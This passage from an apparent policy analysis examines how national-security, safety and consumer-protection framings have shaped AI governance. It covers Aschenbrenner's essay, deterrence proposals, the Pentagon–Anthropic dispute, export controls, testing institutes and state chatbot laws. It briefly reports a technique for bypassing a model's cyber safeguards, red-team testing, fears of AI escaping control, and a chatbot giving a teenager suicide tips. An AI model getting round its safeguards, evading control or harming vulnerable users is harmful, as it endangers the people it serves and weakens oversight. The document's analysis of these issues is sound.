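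In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. They would then speed up research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would soon follow. He argued that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over rivals with nuclear weapons. He expected and wanted the US government to take charge through a program he called "the Project", because he thought AI companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies.

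Aschenbrenner argued for speed partly on safety grounds. He argued that with a lead of a year or two over China, the United States could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, but with a lead of a month or two it could not. Once clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on the technology. He thus wanted American strength to come before limits, much as Baruch had in 1946. He briefly dismissed the idea of a pause.

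A critic who drew on Sears's work replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to describe. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". The scenario that Aschenbrenner said most kept him awake is a better sign of what he feared than these counts. In it, the danger comes from China or another adversary, which steals an American model just before the rapid advance begins.

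The critic made several further arguments:

- If superintelligence is as expensive as Aschenbrenner believed, only a government that regarded it as a matter of survival would pay for it. Declining to treat it that way might delay it by years.
- A secret program would probably sideline the people most concerned about safety, as happened to some of the atomic scientists. It might also keep racing after it had won, since the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb program had failed.
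- A technology that could defeat nuclear deterrence would give rivals a reason to attack before anyone finished it. The same fear could make them willing to negotiate.
- An agreement might be easier than in 1946, because no country yet has superintelligence to give up.

Some readers were unconvinced. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had not ruled out cooperation, but said this did not make cooperation attainable and still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course. Another argued that security officials might be the only people able to act, because leading Republicans seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause but would listen to the military. The critic answered that Republicans care about more than national security, and that ordinary regulation and technical standards remained available even if an appeal to humanity failed.

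The reader who favored approaching security officials expected that doing so would almost inevitably lead to a government project to build the technology. This was the critic's main prediction about security framing, but the reader thought the result was still better than the alternatives. The disagreement was therefore partly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. A lead over China gives researchers the time they need if they can solve the problem in months, as Aschenbrenner believed, but if the problem takes decades or has no solution, the lead only means that the United States reaches the danger first.

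Events since 1945 give some support to the critic's argument about secret programs, but they are weaker evidence on whether cooperation over AI was possible. A failed negotiation in 1946 can be evidence that rivalry obstructs agreements, but not that different language would have produced one.

### Deterring a race for superintelligence

A national-security framing can also support an argument against racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended one a few months earlier.

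Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that China would try to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance. It would see the huge data centers from space and learn about the work through espionage, and it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. The United States could do the same to China. They called this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance, neither has much reason to make one. To keep this deterrence stable, they suggested that governments state clearly what would provoke an attack, put data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough to know that no secret bid is under way.

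The strategy also calls for governments to keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups, which would benefit rival states too. Governments would also compete by making more chips at home and buying more drones. The proposal therefore includes a build-up even though it aims to prevent a race for dominance. It relies mainly on the threat of attack, rather than a binding limit, to restrain that race.

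One objection is that governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. A missile test is visible, but a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. Suppose an intelligence service watches 20 large data centers and has a 2 percent chance each year of mistaking any given one for part of a bid for dominance. If the mistakes are independent, it has about a 33 percent chance of making at least one in a given year, and each could lead to an attack.

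Sabotage may also achieve too little. A nuclear power can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities, while a cyberattack on a data center might only delay a project by a few months and prompt its owners to build several hidden ones. A missile strike would do more damage but could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that clear rules would make it less dangerous. That is a good reason for rivals to communicate better, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage will deter them.

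The nuclear comparison has limits. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. The review also covers formal models of technology races. In some, spending more on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner, and competition is especially dangerous when competitors are nearly level.

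### One sentence about pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023, two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks's organization published a 22-word statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

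The sentence names pandemics, which health agencies usually handle, and nuclear war, which generals and diplomats handle. It mentions no rival country and proposes no policy. Signers who thought mainly of pandemics could imagine safety testing and a regulator, while those who thought of nuclear war could imagine a treaty or deterrence. This vagueness probably helped the organizers gather so many signatures, but it also left governments free to draw very different conclusions.

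Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as an attempt to securitize AI as a threat to all of humanity. It invokes survival but calls only for priority, not extraordinary measures, so it is better described as half of a securitizing move.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They reviewed 81 academic articles on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such warnings distract regulators from existing problems, such as the power of large technology companies. The concern is reasonable because officials have limited time, but a speech that repeats a phrase is weak evidence that the phrase changed policy. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi also found no such distraction among members of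 the public.

### Companies and the cost of losing to China

Some of the companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement later cited a different danger, losing the AI race, when they argued about regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win that race. He traces the belief partly through comments that companies sent the Trump administration in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI plan.

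OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that state laws on AI could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models so that a single national framework could protect both security and innovation. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to energy supplies and the rapid use of AI, warning that developers might otherwise move abroad. It also asked federal agencies to develop the ability to test powerful models for security risks. Anthropic therefore used national security to argue for both less and more oversight in its comments.

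Companies made this kind of argument before chatbots became a public concern. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry with China thus seems to be a convenient objection to almost any proposed rule, whether on privacy, monopoly or catastrophic risk. Like the security establishments that Wæver observed, technology companies have an incentive to stress whichever danger suits their interests.

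Abiri argues that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The first is that a country can keep a technological lead, but the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows companies down substantially, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that the security gained from moving faster exceeds the security lost to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control.

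Abiri's first argument is weaker than it looks. A lead of only a few months might still matter greatly if Aschenbrenner is right that progress will suddenly accelerate, and a small gap can make governments more anxious to speed up. Also, much of the research Abiri cites on whether rules slow innovation is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

The companies' comments show what they thought officials wanted to hear, and perhaps what they believed, but not whether officials would have regulated more strictly without the comments. Abiri himself makes a security argument for limits. He accepts that AI endangers national security and argues that regulation is the better defense.

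### A national emergency as an argument for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, framing AI as a threat to human survival and demanding that companies stop. On December 2, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he feared AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also spoke of jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being.

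Sanders's speech combined several framings. He compared AI companies to a manufacturer whose toys injured children and to a restaurant whose food made customers sick, examples from consumer protection and public health. He also said that he would "rather be safe than sorry", the precautionary argument that Corry associates with risk politics. Earlier in the year, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, he had warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

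Sanders also borrowed a security official's comparison to argue for halting work on AI models. Common Dreams reports that when he asked three companies to pause development, he quoted the head of the CIA, who had called the models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". A defense official could use the same comparison to argue that the United States needs more of these weapons than China has.

Sanders presents the technology and the "oligarchs" who control it as the danger, which helps explain the difference. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, notes that Sanders has called for working with China on AI safety. In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep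 its lead over China.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill of the same name, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and begun to review models. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

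These provisions use a civilian regulator at home and some national security tools abroad. The United States would seek international agreements but also use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. Those controls could make China less willing to cooperate, even though an agreement would be hard to achieve without China. The summary says the ban covers any "person or entity" and mentions no exemption for the armed forces, but it does not explain how the new department would enforce the rules against a classified military program.

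Sanders asked for extraordinary restrictions through the ordinary legislative process. As Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only a president can formally declare a national emergency, so Sanders's speech gave the government no new powers. A president who did declare one could use emergency powers to speed up construction rather than restrict it. In January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency to speed up energy production.

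The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying a more measured approach was necessary.

By early December 2026, the audience that could make the proposal law had not accepted it. Gioino reports that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and no vote followed the December speech. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and he expects to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI. He would still need the votes of colleagues who favor milder rules, and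 either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

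## What governments have built and limited in AI in the name of national security

The American military was adopting AI years before the best-known public warnings about AI catastrophe appeared. Some critics blame such warnings for drawing in the armed forces, reasoning that if experts tell a government that a technology could end civilization, its generals will want to have it first. The simplest version of this argument is therefore wrong about the order of events.

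### Project Maven and the argument from timing

On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a team called Project Maven. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), said the Pentagon had to adopt AI faster "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". It did not mention AI escaping human control. The memo put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge of the team, which first had to build software to identify objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, because there was far more video than analysts could watch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team started with six members and that its tools were soon in use against the Islamic State.

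In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director says Congress gave it the mission of maintaining the American advantage in AI. The first broad controls on selling AI chips to China followed in October 2022, about eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training appeared in March 2023, and the 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed that May.

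The 2023 warnings therefore cannot have started governments' efforts to build and limit AI for national security. The Pentagon's research agency had funded AI research since the 1960s, and in 1983, partly out of fear of Japan's computer industry, it began a program that spent about $1 billion over a decade.

The argument from timing has two weaknesses. First, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking warned about superintelligent machines in 2014, before Project Maven, although nothing in Work's memo suggests they influenced him. Second, a warning can speed up a program it did not start. To find out whether the 2023 warnings did so, historians would need records of what officials read and said to one another, and most of those are still secret.

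Warnings about China and warnings about loss of control also give officials different reasons to act, because getting powerful AI before a rival does not protect against a system that nobody can control. Work's memo and the commission's mission both concern rivals. But both kinds of warning include the claim that AI will be extremely powerful, and an official who believes only that claim has a reason to hurry. Al-Zawahiri seems to have read American warnings about germ weapons this way.

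### A Manhattan Project for AI

The clearest official call for a race came on November 19, 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk quotes the commission's definition of AGI as systems that match or exceed people "across all cognitive domains". The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI and data-center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first. But Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategy.

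The commission can only advise, and two of its members were still making the case to Axios (2025) the following February. Congress passed a defense act in December 2025 that told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but did not create the program. In securitization theory, the proposal was a securitizing move that its formal audience did not accept.

In an executive order of November 24, 2025, President Trump described the Genesis Mission as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He assigned it to the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The mission's stated aims include national security but not AGI.

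The government adopted the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project but nothing like the program the commission had proposed. The order provided no new money, and in December the department announced investments of more than $320 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, so the first announced sum was about 1 percent of the project's inflation-adjusted cost.

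### Pentagon contracts and the war in Iran

The Pentagon started buying from the leading AI companies. In June and July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it announced that award. The Pentagon was spending more on older programs. In May 2025, it had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven system to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven had grown from a video tool into software for planning strikes. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems.

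The official justification was national security. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with Trump's statement that global technological dominance is "a national security imperative". By the definition used here, this was a build-up, and the Pentagon ran its own part.

The armed forces soon used these systems in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions.

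A thousand targets a day is about one every minute and a half. People could still have checked them, since seven reviewers working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. But ten minutes may be too little to discover that a building has changed its use. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports cited by Newsweek attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir denied there was any evidence against its software.

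### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

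Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two possible actions at a meeting in late February, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If the company did not drop the exceptions, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, on the grounds that it was essential to national security, or he might declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, which implies the opposite view of its product.

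On February 27 and March 3, Hegseth and Trump designated Anthropic a risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and forbade defense contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government normally uses such a designation against suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage.

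Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the government's record "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans.

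On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was about sabotage and hostile states and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

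On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. A victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, which by September had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

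The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and that a commander who relies on software needs to know its maker will not switch it off during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But that uncertainty is a better reason to buy from another company than to punish contractors who use Claude for unrelated work.

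The case closely fits the prediction that security framing reduces critics' influence, and it shows how security claims can weaken outside scrutiny. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". In June, according to Constantin, a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That rule limits AI developers' power to restrain the military.

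The defense establishment was divided, however. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Lin's finding suggests that anger at the company's public criticism mattered more than rivalry with China. If so, the security framing would also fail Floyd's test of sincerity.

### Chips for China

The strongest limits governments have put on AI in the name of national security apply mainly to foreigners. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. Officials said that China could use the chips to design weapons and run surveillance systems. The rules have cost American chipmakers a great deal. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the department extended the restrictions to its H20 chip in April 2025.

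The controls limit China without slowing the build-up in the United States. American AI developers and the armed forces can still buy as many chips as they can get, and if anything the controls help them by reducing foreign competition for the supply. China responded in May 2024 by setting up a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its own chip industry. It had wanted its own chips long before 2022, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to pay for them.

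The administration later granted exceptions for money. In the summer of 2025 it allowed H20 sales to resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. New licensing rules in January 2026 made those sales possible. A government that thought these chips endangered the nation's survival would be unlikely to accept such a deal. Nvidia and its supporters argue that selling the chips helps national security, because China will be easier to influence if it depends on American technology. The same framing can thus support selling the chips or banning them, and commercial interests may determine which argument prevails.

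### An order to withdraw two models

The US government has also used export law against an American developer. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate these people from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone three days after launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

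Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

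The government imposed this binding limit on an American company's most advanced products within days and without a new law. No health or consumer agency could easily have acted so fast. If the danger was real, the order may also have produced positive linkage, since hackers threaten many countries. But it restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so the case may be a poor guide to how it would treat other companies.

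### The testing institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The institutes test advanced models, often before release. In a biological test, evaluators may check whether a model can guide someone with little training through the difficult steps of producing a pathogen. In a cyber test, they may give the model a simulated computer network to break into. Other evaluators try to get around the safeguards that should make the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports that both governments, along with private groups, took part in thousands of hours of such testing before it launched Fable 5.

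In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new instructions were to study demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, assess foreign systems, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

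These changes come close to testing the effect of framing, because each institution stayed much the same while its label changed. The British institute remains in the science department and the American one in the Commerce Department, and neither moved to a defense ministry. The British institute kept studying whether AI could escape human control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The institutes seem to have dropped some subjects because of the security label, while the label protected others. It may also have helped the institutes survive under governments that disliked the word "safety".

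Neither institute can forbid a release, and companies give them access voluntarily. Their tests limit companies only when another authority acts on the results, as export officials could.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The companies promised internal safety controls, teams to monitor them, external audits and board oversight.

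The accord had no dates until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now agreed to do:

- By December 31, 2026, it is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

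The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and each company sets its own minimum standards. The accord therefore does not count as a limit, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force.

The choice of agency fits the claim better. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, and one of his deputies on it, Emil Michael, is a senior Pentagon official. Intelligence and defense officials are overseeing measures that resemble ordinary product safety. The task force also includes civilian officials, so the military has not taken full control.

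### Rules for the armed forces

The American government has placed a few limits on its own military use of AI, mostly in security language. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, allowed autonomous weapons but called for senior officials to review most new ones and for commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued in October 2024, directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework forbade some uses, such as letting AI replace human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China each affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

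The framework shows that security framing can sometimes restrain the military, and it resembles Cold War arms control. But it prohibited things that the armed forces had little wish to do, and a later president can revoke such instructions. The statement with Xi was not a treaty.

### Whether talk of a race lowers safety standards

Security framing could also change how safe a military system has to be before anyone uses it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that claims of an AI arms race with China are lowering this standard, and that AI companies and AI safety groups share the blame.

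Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped invent the modern analysis of technological risk. He distinguished the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from how much risk people will accept, which in a democracy is a public decision. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. The United States was in a real arms race at the time, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why a race should excuse the lack of such limits for AI today.

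In older industries, engineers have to show that a particular system, in a particular setting, meets a threshold fixed in advance. Under one widely used scale, a protective system with the highest rating may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. No public body has set a comparable figure for AI, and some argue that companies have filled the gap with tests of their own. These tests mostly measure general abilities, such as solving puzzles. A good score is little evidence of whether a model can translate an intercepted phone call well enough to help choose a target.

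Khlaaf and West also note that the Pentagon replaced a task force on AI models with a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the Navy's chief information officer had recommended against using commercial models in operations. They conclude that haste could weaken the United States against China, because unreliable models make mistakes in battle and give hackers new ways into military systems.

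The best reply is that delay can also kill people. Suppose human analysts misidentify 5 percent of targets and an AI system misidentifies 3 percent. The system would fall far short of the standard for a nuclear plant, but using it would still spare lives. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a benchmark because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is a good one where a single flaw could affect a thousand targets at once, or where a faster system leads an army to strike more often. It is weaker for a narrow task on which the military can test people and software side by side.

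Their evidence also does not show that talk of a race caused the lower standards. They do not compare standards before and after such talk began, and one of their main examples, Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, had little to do with competition with China. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports part of their argument and complicates the rest. They point out that Anthropic's chief executive had called for preserving America's lead in AI. Yet a year later the company refused to support autonomous weapons because AI was not reliable enough, a position close to their own, and the Pentagon treated this caution as the danger.

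### Who took charge and what they limited

The table applies the four outcome questions to the main American measures and to the British institute.

| Measure | Agency in charge | What it built | What it limited | Does the limit bind the military? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (2017) | Pentagon intelligence office | Video analysis, later strike planning | Nothing | No limit |
| Manhattan Project proposal (2024) | None; Congress did not adopt it | Nothing | Nothing | No limit |
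| Pentagon contracts (2025) | Pentagon AI office | Up to $800 million of AI services | Nothing by law | No limit |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | Energy Department | Research models and computing, starting with $320 million | Nothing | No limit |
| Action against Anthropic (2026) | Pentagon | Nothing directly | Use of Claude in defense work; binding, under appeal | Yes as to Claude, no as to autonomous weapons |
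| Chip export controls (2022) | Commerce Department | Nothing directly | Sales to China; binding, since loosened | No |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Officials using export law | Nothing | Foreigners' access; binding | Not aimed at the military |
| Testing institutes (renamed 2025) | British science department, US Commerce Department | Government testing capacity | Nothing by themselves | No |
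| White House accord (2026) | Task force under the intelligence director | Nothing | Nothing binding | No |
| Framework on military AI (2024) | White House | Faster adoption of AI | Some uses, including in nuclear decisions; binding on agencies | Yes |

Governments have both built and limited AI in the name of national security, but the binding limits fall mostly on foreigners or on a single company. None of the measures stops American developers from training more powerful models. The defense establishment runs the military programs, while the Commerce and Energy departments run much of the rest.

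Commercial competition explains much of this record at least as well as fear of China does. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made about $400 billion in capital investments, much of it for AI. That total is about 500 times the combined ceiling of the four Pentagon contracts. Companies would have built most of these systems to win customers even if no official had mentioned a rival country. Commercial pressure could also explain the paid exceptions to the chip controls and the preference for voluntary pledges.

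Some of these actions likely had causes other than national-security framing. Drone video was overwhelming analysts in 2017, and software that could sort it was useful even against an enemy with no AI program. Trump's administration opposed many kinds of regulation that had no connection with China, and Britain may have renamed its institute mainly to please Washington. National-security framing probably mattered most where it gave officials powers they otherwise lacked, as when they blacklisted an American supplier or forced it to withdraw its newest models overnight.

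## What has been limited in AI in the name of health, consumer safety and the environment

Most of the rules that bind AI companies in general come from American states, the European Union and local voters. Supporters have justified these rules as protection for children, patients, consumers, neighbors or the public. Such rules can restrict how people use AI, where companies build data centers, or how capable a model may be. Only a limit on capabilities would directly prevent a company from training a more powerful model.

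### Chatbots, children and therapy

A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that can keep up something like a personal relationship with its user. In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, one of the first laws on such systems. The law's text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk with anyone unless the operator has a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people at risk to a crisis line. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will collect annual reports from July 2027, but the law gives it no power to punish anyone, so enforcement depends on lawsuits by injured users.

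In 2025 Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In September 2026 the state replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a much stricter law, SB 1119, and named it after him. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications (text of the law in CalMatters, 2026). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

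Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) describes the bill as requiring annual independent audits, but the final law requires the first audit by 2029 and later ones every two years, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032. An earlier version also let families seek punitive damages.

New York followed on October 28, 2026, with a law that bans 12 kinds of chatbot behavior toward minors, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) lets the attorney general ask a court to make a company give up what it gained from a violation, including by destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company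 could in principle lose a model it had already built, although the penalty depends on how the company got its data, not on how capable the model is. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom ABC News quotes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), thinks some of the categories are so broad that nobody can tell where ordinary conversation ends and illegal behavior begins.

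The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and record keeping, but may not let it talk with clients as a therapist would, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions by itself. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes the head of the state's licensing department, who justified the law by pointing to computer programs whose responses "harm patients". The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it may well not cover a general chatbot that discusses a user's troubles.

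| Law | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injured users, through lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Attorney general and other public prosecutors; harmed children can also sue | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Signed; main duties start July 2027 |
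| New York chatbot law | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus loss of gains | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois therapy law | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026 and found the laws broadly alike. Tennessee forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

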